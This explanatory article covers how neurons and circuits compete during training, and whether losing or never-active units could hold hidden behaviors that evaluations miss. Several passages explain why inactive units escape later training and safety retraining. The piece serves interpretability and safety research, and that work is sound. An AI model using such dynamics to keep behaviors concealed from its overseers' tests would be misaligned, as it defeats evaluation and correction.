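# How neurons, features and circuits compete during training, and whether the losers can hold hidden behaviors

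## Background: neurons, features, circuits and what they compete for

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small parts that pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between these parts, until the network gives useful outputs. Some neurons and groups of connected neurons grow early and do most of a task, while others stall, shrink or stop activating. Researchers describe this as competition.

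This matters for AI safety because developers judge a model largely by running it on test inputs. If a part of the model stays idle on every test input, the results can't show what it would do on other inputs. The worry is that idle parts could hold a hidden behavior, meaning something a model does on some inputs that its evaluations did not reveal. Idle parts do exist, but that doesn't mean they hold behaviors.

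A unit is any part of a network whose activity researchers can measure separately, and the simplest is the neuron. Units compete only in the figurative sense that a training change that improves one often reduces the change another receives.

### One neuron, with numbers

The neurons discussed here are in feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias: z = w·x + b. An activation function then turns z into the neuron's output. The classic choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014) describes ReLU as a competition between the weighted sum and a fixed value of zero.

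Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2. On the input (2, 0.4) the sum is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the neuron outputs 0.8. On the input (0.4, 1) the sum is 0.2 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the neuron outputs 0.

A neuron in a language model adds its output to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. That output is the neuron's activation times its one fixed output vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

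Most current language models use a gated activation, SwiGLU, instead of ReLU. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums, called "gate" and "up" in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), and multiplies a smoothed version of the gate by the up value. The smoothing turns a gate value of 2 into about 1.76 and a gate value of −6 into about −0.015. Because the smoothed gate is almost never exactly zero, calling a neuron inactive requires choosing a cut-off. The product can also be negative, and then the neuron subtracts its vector from the stream.

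Gradient descent sets the network's weights. It calculates how the error between the network's output and a target would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the example neuron feeds the network's only output through a fixed outgoing weight of 1, and the target for the input (2, 0.4) is 1.0. The error is 0.2. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, each incoming weight changes by 0.1 × 0.2 × its input. The weights become 0.54 and −0.992, the bias becomes 0.22, and the neuron now outputs about 0.90 on the same input.

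If another neuron had already supplied the missing 0.2, the error would have been zero and the example neuron would have learned nothing from that input. It also learns nothing from (0.4, 1), because its output stays at 0 when its weights change slightly, which makes the gradient zero however large the error is. With a bias of −10, the neuron might output 0 on every training input. The gradient for its weights would then always be zero, and it would keep outputting 0 unless changes in earlier layers altered its inputs.

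### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to its own orientation. They checked this with real images, with synthetic curves, and by rebuilding the detector with weights set by hand. They conceded that these tests did not rule out a rare second kind of input that makes the same neurons fire.

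A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out one computation. In InceptionV1, for example, simple line and curve detectors feed better curve detectors, which feed detectors for circles and spirals.

Features and neurons do not match one to one. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues explained such neurons by superposition, the proposal that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Under this proposal, a single feature is a pattern across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Anthropic in 2022, developed the idea further, according to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*.

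Late in 2026 Cammarata, one of the original proponents of superposition, changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that ordinary architectural problems, rather than superposition, explain the tangled late layers of InceptionV1. He finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret after fixing those problems without changing the model size or training data. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations into entries from a large dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

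These results make neurons a better unit of study than many researchers assumed a year earlier. The results are weaker evidence about rare events, because a neuron can serve one function on almost every sampled input and another on inputs that the sample seldom contains.

### What units compete for

The most basic resource that units share is the remaining error, the gap between the network's output and the target. All units learn from this gap, so whichever unit reduces it first leaves less for the rest. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) isolates this effect with duplicate neurons that initially make identical contributions to the output. If the duplicates also divide their size between incoming and outgoing weights in the same way, they stay identical and end with equal shares of the feature. If one divides its size differently, it adapts at a different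 speed and takes over the feature, while the others' contributions decay.

The residual stream also has a fixed number of dimensions, and features with overlapping directions interfere with one another when later layers read them. Storing another feature helps only if it reduces error by more than the interference adds.

Many training recipes limit the size of the weights through weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step unless the gradient counteracts it. A neuron that does too little to reduce the error therefore shrinks toward zero. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) studies this in a two-layer network of 200 ReLU neurons. The network fits its data quickly, while the neurons still point in scattered directions. The neurons then shrink and finally align along a few common directions, so the large layer behaves like a much smaller one.

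In some designs, units also compete to be selected. A mixture-of-experts model has a router that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Other designs keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. A unit that isn't selected for a token gets no direct training signal from it.

Competition between circuits is harder to define than competition between neurons, because circuits share neurons and have no agreed boundaries. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began with a Darwinian picture of circuits under selection and concluded that its predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit. Claims about neurons winning or losing are easier to test than the same claims about circuits.

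### Competitive learning and the units that never win

Runaway winners have been a problem for nearly as long as machine learning has existed. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron in the 1950s, tried to make one sort patterns into two sets without a teacher. His rule strengthened connections that were active with patterns in one set and weakened those active with patterns in the other. Eventually every pattern fell into the same set, because weights could grow without limit and so the set that began with a majority got most of the reinforcement. Rosenblatt fixed this by limiting growth, for example by shrinking all weights by a fixed fraction before each update, much as weight decay does now.

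Rumelhart and Zipser recount that story and build on it in *Competitive Learning* (1986), a reprint of their 1985 paper. In their system, all units in a cluster receive the same input, the unit with the largest weighted sum wins, and only the winner learns. The weights on each unit's input lines always sum to 1. When a unit wins, each of its lines loses a fraction g of its weight, and the total removed is divided equally among the active lines. For example, if g = 0.2 and a unit with weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) wins on a pattern with the first two lines active, its weights become (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20), which makes it more likely to win on similar patterns.

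The rule can find structure without labels. In one experiment, the patterns were pairs of neighboring points on a 4 × 4 grid, and the cluster had two units. After 400 trials, each unit responded to one coherent half of the grid, although nothing in the network encoded which points were neighbors. The dividing line differed between runs because it depended on the starting weights and the order of the patterns. Starting weights also affect the outcome under gradient descent. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) used them to predict each neuron's eventual share of the work, and the predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.948 or more on a logarithmic scale.

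Rumelhart and Zipser ran into a problem when they moved to images of letters, which left many input lines permanently off. A unit that happened to start with most of its weight on those lines never won, so it never learned and could not start winning. They remarked that this "takes the competition out of competitive learning". The MATLAB Neural Network Toolbox manual page *Bias Learning Rule (learncon)* (2005) calls such units "dead neurons".

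They tried two remedies. In leaky learning, the losers also move toward each pattern, at about a tenth of the winner's rate, until they are close enough to win some patterns. The other remedy gives each unit an adjustable threshold that falls when the unit loses and rises when it wins.

In *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988), DeSieno argued that leaky learning pulls every unit toward the average of all inputs and distorts the final division. His "conscience" mechanism tracks how often each unit wins and handicaps those that win more than an equal share. In a test with 15 units, plain competitive learning had not reached the proper distribution after 32,000 steps, while the version with a conscience reached an even one after 3,200. When he left a gap in the range of inputs, only one unit crossed it under plain competitive learning, and that unit then won every input on the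 far side.

DeSieno acknowledged that the conscience mechanism leaves units less sensitive where inputs are densest. Forcing equal use also does not necessarily produce the best division of labor, since a unit may be rarely used because what it detects is rare.

In 1990, *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations* described a less competitive method, which subtracts from the input whatever the first group of units has captured and gives the remainder to the next group. Later units then learn something new instead of competing to learn the same thing, much as neurons under gradient descent learn from the error that other neurons leave.

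### A network with competition built in

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, in *Compete to Compute* (2013), introduced local winner-take-all competition into networks trained by gradient descent. They grouped neurons in pairs. Only the neuron with the higher activation in each pair passed on its value, and the error signal flowed back only through that neuron. The network misclassified 1.28 percent of handwritten digits, while a comparable ReLU network misclassified 1.43 percent, both without using the images' two-dimensional layout.

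Their test of forgetting bears more directly on idle units. They trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9 with a fresh output layer, then restored the old output layer and retested on 0 to 4. Error on the old digits rose to about 6 percent in the competitive network, 17 percent in the ReLU network and 58 percent in a network of older sigmoid neurons. They suggest that neurons specific to the old digits seldom fire on the new ones, so training hardly changes them. The task is small and the results varied considerably over the ten runs. Still, any unit that stays silent during later training receives no gradient and can keep what it learned earlier. Weight decay works against this, since it shrinks idle weights too.

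Srivastava and colleagues also noted that a ReLU neuron that never fires never trains, which wastes capacity, whereas the loser in a pair can become the winner when its partner's weights change. Their 2014 follow-up found that assignments still settle early. In the first passes through the data, a typical neuron switched between on and off for up to 20 percent of examples from one pass to the next. After about three passes, it switched for less than 5 percent.

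### Dead, dormant, rarely triggered and never used

People often speak of "unused" parts of a network as if they were all alike. Four cases need separating.

| Case | What a measurement shows | What it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Dead unit | No activity on a large, stated sample of inputs | Nothing that affects the sample; possibly a response to inputs outside it |
| Dormant unit | Average activity below a stated fraction of its layer's average | A response to rare inputs, which the average conceals |
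| Rarely triggered circuit made of busy units | Every unit looks ordinary; only the combination is rare | A complete behavior that a count of idle units would not find |
| Capacity that was never used | Perhaps some activity, but ablation (switching the unit off) changes nothing | No behavior yet; later training could put one there |

Whether a unit counts as "dead" always depends on the sample. A unit that fires on one token in ten million has about a 90 percent chance of never firing in a sample of one million. As a rule of thumb, if a unit never fires in n independent tokens, its true firing rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Average activation can also mislead, because a neuron that fires strongly on one token in 100,000 has a tiny average but may still determine the output on that token.

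We can infer even less from a neuron's silence on a single token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the loss within 2.9 percent of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The largest model can do without most of its neurons on any given token, but which neurons it can do without changes from token to token.

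A rare behavior can be built from parts that are often active. If six features each appear independently on a tenth of all tokens, all six coincide on about one token in a million. A circuit that responds to that coincidence can consist of frequently active units, and its last step can be carried out by a neuron that also has another function. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare "Tornado" mode. Shone and Dunlap show a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, that contributes the name John both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neither example is harmful, but a harmful behavior could use the same arrangement.

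Of the four, dead units, dormant units and rarely triggered circuits could, by definition alone, hold a behavior that tests miss. The circuits would be the hardest to notice because their individual parts look ordinary. Which of these hold such behaviors in practice depends on how training divides work across the network, whether units that stop activating keep what they learned, and whether anything pushes rarely needed behaviors into rarely used parts of the network.

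## Theory: why a small early advantage decides which units win

In the competitive learning systems of the 1980s, some units came to dominate because only the winner of each round learned. Gradient descent has no such rule, and any unit can change at any step. But theorists have derived similar winner-take-all dynamics for it, in which an early advantage grows until one or a few units do nearly all of a task. They derive these dynamics from two facts about training: units that already contribute more tend to grow faster, and all units learn from the same remaining error.

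### Stronger patterns come first

The cleanest mathematics comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function. They can compute only linear functions, so they have little practical use, but their training is nonlinear because the weights in their layers multiply one another. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training equations for a network with one hidden layer.

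They split the relationship between inputs and targets into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode links one direction in the input to one direction in the output, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data. Let u be the network's current version of that link, which is the product of the weights into the hidden layer and the weights out of it. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights start small and balanced, then

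τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor s − u is the error that remains in this mode. The factor u appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so a link that is still tiny grows slowly. The solution is an S-shaped curve with a long plateau, a rapid rise and a leveling off at s. The time it takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

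Suppose two modes have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at u = 0.001. The stronger mode reaches half its final value after about 1.04τ, when the weaker one is still below 1 percent of its own. The weaker mode reaches half its final value after about 3.45τ.

In this solution the modes don't hinder each other, and strength alone sets the order in which they are learned. Modes compete when the starting weights don't already give each one its own direction in the hidden layer. The equations then contain a term that pushes the weights of different modes apart until they do, which delays learning. Modes also compete when the hidden layer is too small to hold them all. A layer of ten neurons ends up with the ten strongest modes, because every other selection is unstable. The formula also approximated a small nonlinear network reasonably well, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably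 depends on the task.

### From patterns to individual neurons

A linear network doesn't determine which neurons win, because many arrangements of its hidden layer compute the same function. Individual neurons matter when the network has an activation function.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes two-layer networks that start from very small weights, and calls a neuron "dormant" while its weights are close to zero. "Small" is a less confusing word, because "dormant" could be misread as meaning that the neuron rarely fires.

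Small neurons barely affect the output, and in a two-layer network neurons influence one another only through the remaining error. Each small neuron therefore develops independently. It turns toward directions in which its output correlates with the error, and it turns much faster than it grows. Eventually one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output. It grows quickly, the loss drops, and the large neurons adjust together until they can reduce the error no further. The neurons that are still small then repeat the process on the remaining error. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes this cycle as competition among small neurons followed by collaboration among large ones.

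A neuron that loses one round can therefore still win a later one. Kunin and colleagues trained 18 neurons to add numbers modulo 20, with a target made of three waves of decreasing strength. The network learned the waves in order from strongest to weakest, and a different group of neurons learned each one.

*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026) also finds that neurons develop independently at first. At each step, the useful part of most neurons' weights grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η, where η is the learning rate, while the irrelevant part stays roughly constant. Because this growth is multiplicative, a neuron that starts ahead of another keeps the same proportional lead if both grow at the same rate, and widens it if it grows faster.

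*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) explains in three steps why the rates differ in a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons that learns to sort inputs into two classes.

The neurons first align. A ReLU neuron learns only from the examples that activate it, meaning those that make its weighted sum positive. Early in training, when every prediction is close to 50 percent, the gradient turns the neuron toward the difference between the examples that activate it from one class and those from the other. Neurons that start out pointing in similar directions are activated by similar examples, so they turn toward a shared target direction.

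Alignment then unlocks growth. A neuron far from its target direction mostly turns, and it grows faster as the angle closes. Let a be the length of the neuron's incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights, and let δ be the angle to the target direction. While the error is still high,

da/dt = λ g cos(δ) a,

where λ is the learning rate and g measures the strength of the error signal that the group shares. The solution is exponential growth. Two neurons that start at the same size therefore drift apart by a factor of

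exp(λg × (cos δ₁ − cos δ₂) × t).

For example, if two neurons have alignments (cosines) of 0.9 and 0.5, then by the time λg × t reaches 10, both have grown, the first by a factor of about 8,100 and the second by about 150. The ratio of these factors is exp(4), or about 55.

Finally, as the best-aligned neurons grow, they reduce the error on the examples that the whole group responds to. This shrinks g for every neuron in the group, so the slower neurons stop growing while they are still small. This gives a mechanism for the finding that starting weights predict each neuron's eventual share of the work. Pinson also offers it as an explanation of winning tickets, the small subnetworks that match the full network when trained alone from their original starting weights.

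### How well the race holds up on images

Pinson tested the theory on a two-class task built from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One class contained airplanes and cats, and the other contained cars and birds. The network had 250 hidden neurons, very small starting weights and only 200 training images. After training, many neurons pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Merging them reduced the network to 150 hidden neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1 percent. A neuron's alignment at step 500, before the loss had dropped, predicted its final size very well.

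The merging result is good evidence of alignment but weak evidence about idle neurons. The 100 neurons that disappeared were near-copies of others, and they may have been active until the merge.

The effect also weakened under more ordinary conditions. With larger, more conventional starting weights, the early plateau disappeared, exponential growth was less distinct, and merging neurons increased the loss. With 2,000 images, the growth pattern was even fainter, but early alignment still predicted final size. Pinson expects the same on complex data in general. When there are more directions to learn, there are more separate races, with fewer neurons in each and smaller gaps between them.

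Losers sometimes catch up, for two reasons. Groups of neurons grow at different speeds, so a small neuron may belong to a group that has not started growing yet. The target directions also change once the loss begins to fall, because finer statistics of the data start to matter and changing biases alter which examples activate each neuron. A neuron that was poorly aligned with the first target may be well aligned with the next. Removing every small neuron early in training could therefore remove capacity the network needs later.

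### Two units sharing one task

A simplified example shows what happens to a loser. It is an illustration, not a published result. Two units contribute a₁ and a₂ to a task that is complete when the contributions add up to 1:

da_i/dt = c_i a_i (1 − a₁ − a₂).

The constant c_i measures how well unit i is aligned. If c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.5, and both units start at 0.001, dividing one equation by the other shows that a₂ grows by the square root of the factor by which a₁ grows. Both stop growing when their sum reaches 1, at a₁ ≈ 0.97 and a₂ ≈ 0.03.

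The loser ends with about 3 percent of the task, but it is 31 times larger than when it started. It stopped growing because no error was left, and nothing in the equation shrinks it. If someone deleted the winner, the error would return and the loser would start growing again. It would be doing half the task after about 7 units of time, compared with about 14 if it started from 0.001.

| Starting size of each unit | Growth constants | Final contributions |
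|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.97 and 0.03 |
| 0.000001 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.999 and 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 1 and 0.9 | 0.66 and 0.34 |
| 0.000001 | 1 and 0.9 | 0.80 and 0.20 |

Smaller starting sizes give a more lopsided result, because exponential growth continues for longer before the error nears zero. This fits the weaker contrasts that Pinson found with larger starting weights. The last two rows show that a 10 percent difference in growth rate produces a single winner only if the units start extremely small.

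### Shared pathways and the choice of optimizer

In a deeper network, a whole pathway can gain the early advantage. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks that are linear except for switches that turn pathways on or off for each input, which is roughly what ReLU neurons do. One task had ten input sources and ten output destinations, with the same mapping for every source-destination pair. The network could solve it with 100 separate pathways or one shared pathway.

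The shared pathway won because it grew fastest, since every pair of source and destination trained it. Once training covered about 40 percent of the pairs, the shared pathway won reliably, and the network also handled pairs it had never trained on. This required small starting weights. With large ones, the network could fit the training pairs while its hidden features barely changed, and it failed on new pairs.

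If large models share this bias, it works against a dedicated circuit for a rare situation only if a general circuit already handles that situation. If the general circuit gets it wrong, there is still error for a dedicated circuit to reduce.

The bias also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, a fast optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. Muon splits the gradient for a whole weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all equal strength. In a linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns every mode at the same speed, so the weakest modes finish first. In a simplified attention layer, gradient descent trains the attention heads one by one, while simplified Muon trains them all together.

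On the same routing task, with seven sources and seven destinations, ordinary gradient descent found the shared solution. Simplified Muon fit the training pairs just as well, but it memorized each pair separately and failed on new ones. These are toy networks, and a large language model may behave differently. Still, the results show that whether the strongest pattern wins early depends partly on the optimizer. A model trained with Muon might keep more special-case solutions than one trained with gradient descent.

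### Gradient starvation

Features, like neurons, can compete. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for when frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) worked out the theory for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

With two classes, the training signal from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. At the start, p is about 0.5. If one easy feature raises the score for the correct answer to 5, p becomes 0.993 and the signal falls to about 0.0067, which is about 75 times smaller. The example then provides very little signal for learning its other features.

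Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network of 500 hidden neurons to sort points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training didn't help, and neither did weight decay, the Adam optimizer or dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

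They define feature 1 as starving feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. The condition is dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0, where z₂* is the final response to feature 2 and s₁ is the strength of feature 1. They prove that this happens in a two-class task when feature 1 is the stronger of two coupled features and the network is so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. Hidden features barely change in such a network and its neurons don't compete, so features can compete even without competition between neurons.

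They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. The strong feature can no longer drive the error to almost zero, so the network keeps learning the weaker feature. In the example with points on a plane, the network then learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates.

Starvation requires two features that help with the same examples. In the 2018 analysis, the rare feature always appears with the common one. If a rare feature is the only clue to the right answer on some inputs, the error on those inputs stays high and training keeps pushing the network to learn the feature. Starvation can explain why a network never learns a redundant feature, but it is no reason to expect a network to miss a rare behavior that its training data reward.

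### What happens to weights that training stops using

The loser freezes in the two-unit example, but most large models train with weight decay, which shrinks weights that receive no gradient. AdamW, a common version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step, multiplies every weight by 1 − 0.0003 × 0.1 = 0.99997 at each step when the learning rate is 0.0003 and the decay setting is 0.1. At that rate, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 23,000 steps and falls to 5 percent of its size in 100,000. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate over time, which slows the decay. A neuron's influence fades faster than its individual weights because its incoming and outgoing weights shrink together. Once these weights and the bias have halved, the neuron contributes a quarter of what it did.

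Adding weight decay to the two-unit example subtracts d × a_i from each unit's growth, where d is small. The winner settles where its growth balances the decay, which leaves a permanent error of d. The loser responds to that error at half the rate, so relative to its size it gains 0.5d and loses d, and it shrinks exponentially toward zero. Weight decay therefore erases a loser that would otherwise have stayed frozen, but slowly, so a short training run may end first.

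Adam's rescaling has the opposite effect. It divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can take steps about as large as a weight with big ones. With averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.95, which are common for language models, one isolated gradient after a long period with none moves a weight by a total of about six learning rates, however small the gradient is. For a weight of 0.02 and the settings above, this offsets roughly 3,000 steps of decay.

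That calculation is idealized. In practice, other inputs usually produce small, noisy gradients for the weight between uses, and these reduce the effect of the rare gradient. The calculation still shows why a weight can survive on very occasional use, provided each use pushes it back in the same direction.

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) measured Adam's effect at the start of training. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open language model, and tracked the neurons most important for several grammar tasks. Neurons that two of the tasks came to share received 2.25 times as much gradient as the neurons for a related task that the model was failing to learn, and the ratio later rose to 2.73. Even so, the weights of both groups changed by about the same amount and stayed about the same size. After step 92 the model began to learn the neglected task, but only about a tenth as strongly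 as the others. Li and Li don't claim that the gradient gap caused the split.

### Units that are never active

A unit that loses the competition still responds to the training data, unlike a neuron that never activates on that data. This distinction matters for hidden behaviors.

Take a ReLU neuron with weighted sum z = w·x + b, output h and outgoing weight v. Let e be the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's contribution v × h changes, and let the gate G be 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For each training input, the gradients are

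- for the outgoing weight: e × h
- for the incoming weights: e × v × G × x
- for the bias: e × v × G

If z is negative on every training input, then h, G and all three gradients are always 0. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024), which studies both ordinary gradient descent and Adam, proves a formal version of this for the incoming weights and the bias.

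The argument has two sides. Training data that never activate the neuron can't teach it anything. They also can't remove anything it already holds.

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (1, 1), a bias of −3 and an outgoing weight of 5, and both inputs stay between 0 and 1 throughout training. The weighted sum of the inputs plus the bias, z, is then never above −1, so the neuron outputs 0. On the input (2, 2), z is 1 and the neuron adds 5 to the network's output. Gradients from the training data would not change this response, and tests on similar data would not reveal it.

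By the same argument, a neuron that has been silent since the start of training is unlikely to contain an organized behavior. Its weights are still close to random, so any response to a strange input is accidental. For a silent neuron to contain an organized behavior, either earlier data must have activated and trained it or someone must have set its weights deliberately, and the inputs that activate it must then have disappeared from training.

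The protection is also imperfect. Weight decay still applies, and its effect depends on whether it includes biases, which many training setups exempt. If the bias is exempt, the neuron in the example would stop responding to (2, 2) once its incoming weights had shrunk by a quarter, which takes about 9,600 steps at the settings above. Changes in earlier layers can also make the neuron active again. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) notes that inactive neurons have difficulty recovering, while *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ReLU neurons are often inactive for some steps but rarely for the whole of training.

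Silence protects the SwiGLU neurons in current language models even less. When the gate is at −6, its slope has a magnitude of about 0.012, compared with about 1 when the gate is strongly positive. The small gradient slows retraining but doesn't block it completely, because Adam can scale up a small, consistent gradient into a normal step.

A frozen loser has even less protection. Its gradient is small only because the error is small, so it will start to change as soon as new data bring new errors. A truly inactive ReLU neuron will not change, however large those errors are. Further safety training could therefore rewrite many little-used units but miss the ones that its data never activate.

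### What the theory leaves out

Most of these results describe networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. In a deep network, a neuron's inputs change as earlier layers learn, and its best direction depends on what later layers do with its output. The results on attention cover simplified linear versions, without the softmax step used in real attention heads. Large models also learn many patterns at once. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that real loss curves often show no visible steps, although many small steps could add up to a smooth curve.

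Measurements in a real language model support parts of the theory and complicate others. In one of Li and Li's two training runs, the two grammar tasks shared a stable core of 165 neurons, and another 1,124 neurons entered and left the shared group at least three times within the first 85 steps. Between 53 and 79 percent of the eventual winners already made a positive contribution at step 1, but about half would have done so if the signs were random. These results cover only the very beginning of training, since a full run of this model lasts 143,000 steps.

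*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) follows the same model for much longer. It tracks the few residual-stream dimensions that carry extremely large values on a "sink" token, one on which many attention heads concentrate by default. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the three largest dimensions grew from 55 to 99 percent of the token's total squared size. This looks like winner-take-all dynamics, but the theory above doesn't fully account for it, because the dimensions that collapsed had gradients comparable to those of the survivors, and their early positions did not explain which would last. The paper leaves the cause unresolved.

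## Small-network experiments: which of several solutions survives

For a few small tasks, researchers can list all the possible solutions, which nobody can do for a language model's tasks. They can then follow each solution through training and test whether its early strength determines if it survives.

### Modular addition: 29 circles and a few survivors

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus, as a clock face does with hours. With a modulus of 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on this task in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. The networks represented each number from 0 to 58 with an embedding, a learned list of 128 values. Two hidden layers of 100 neurons each then turned a pair of embeddings into an answer.

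A network can solve the task by arranging the numbers around a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. There are 29 such circles, one for each frequency k from 1 to 29, and circle k puts the number t at the angle 2πkt/59. On circle 1 the numbers go around once in order, and on circle 2 they go around twice, so the angle between consecutive numbers is twice as large. A random starting embedding contains a rough trace of every circle. Ding and colleagues measured the strength of each circle, which they call its signal, throughout training. Three to five circles survived, and the signals of the rest fell almost to zero.

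Circles with a stronger initial signal were more likely to survive. Researchers trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the training examples. The correlation between a circle's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. The researchers also changed the initial signal of single circles by hand, which showed that a strong initial signal helps cause survival. A circle that started far above the average survived almost every time, and one that started far below it rarely did.

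The first few training steps mattered too. Weight decay was strong enough to shrink every signal at first, and the circles that shrank least tended to survive. In Pinson's experiments, by contrast, the winning neurons started with tiny weights and outgrew their competitors. A linear classifier that used both the initial signal and its early change separated survivors from losers with 83.8 percent accuracy. If 3 to 5 of 29 circles survive, guessing that every circle dies is right 83 to 90 percent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is impressive only if the test included a larger share of survivors.

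In another experiment, Ding and colleagues gave two circles a clear initial signal and set all the others to nearly zero. The stronger of the two always survived. The weaker one survived more often when its initial signal was stronger, but sometimes a circle that had started near zero recovered instead. The researchers have no explanation for these recoveries.

The network also needs several circles together to do the task well. When all but one were removed, it failed. With two circles the error was still high, and with three it fell almost to zero. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from the correct answer. On circle 1 the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.994, so a little noise can reverse the order. Adding the scores from circle 8, where those neighbors are much farther away, widens the gap between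 the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer from about 0.006 to about 0.32.

Three circles are enough to solve the task, but a network started with only the two circles that had ended up strongest in an earlier run solved it with those two and learned faster than usual. Starting with two randomly chosen circles worked less well, and the network ended up with at least three. A network started with only the strongest circle ended up with four.

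More circles survived in larger embeddings, and fewer survived under stronger weight decay. With no weight decay, all 29 survived, and the network failed on sums outside its training data. Ding and colleagues could also approximate the changes in signal with a linear equation in which each circle's growth depends on the strength of the others. Some pairs of circles increased each other's growth and others reduced it. After about 1,000 of the 30,000 training steps, the gradient on the embedding was negligible and weight decay caused most of the remaining change. This suggests that losing circles faded mainly because no gradient maintained them.

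### Grokking: memorizing first, generalizing later

In grokking, a network first fits its training examples perfectly but does poorly on new ones. Much later, with no change in the data, it suddenly becomes accurate on new ones too.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the neurons behind this jump. Each input was a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer was the product of three of them. A network with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply. The researchers kept the neurons with the largest incoming weights and looked for the smallest such group that gave the same predictions as the whole network.

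Before the jump, the predictions depended on a large part of the network, but afterward 6 or 8 neurons were enough to make them in each of five runs. Until shortly before the jump, these neurons had about the same average weight size as the rest. Then they grew rapidly, while the neurons that had dominated during memorization decayed. Most of the 1,000 neurons ended close to zero.

The eventual winners were largely inactive while the network was memorizing. A count of active neurons at that stage would have classed them as unused, although they later did all of the network's computation. The training error was already close to zero, so it didn't signal the coming change either.

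Competition produced a small solution, but not the smallest possible. Using one neuron for each combination of three signs would take eight neurons, but Merrill and colleagues found a construction that needs only six. A four-neuron solution also exists, but none of their runs produced it.

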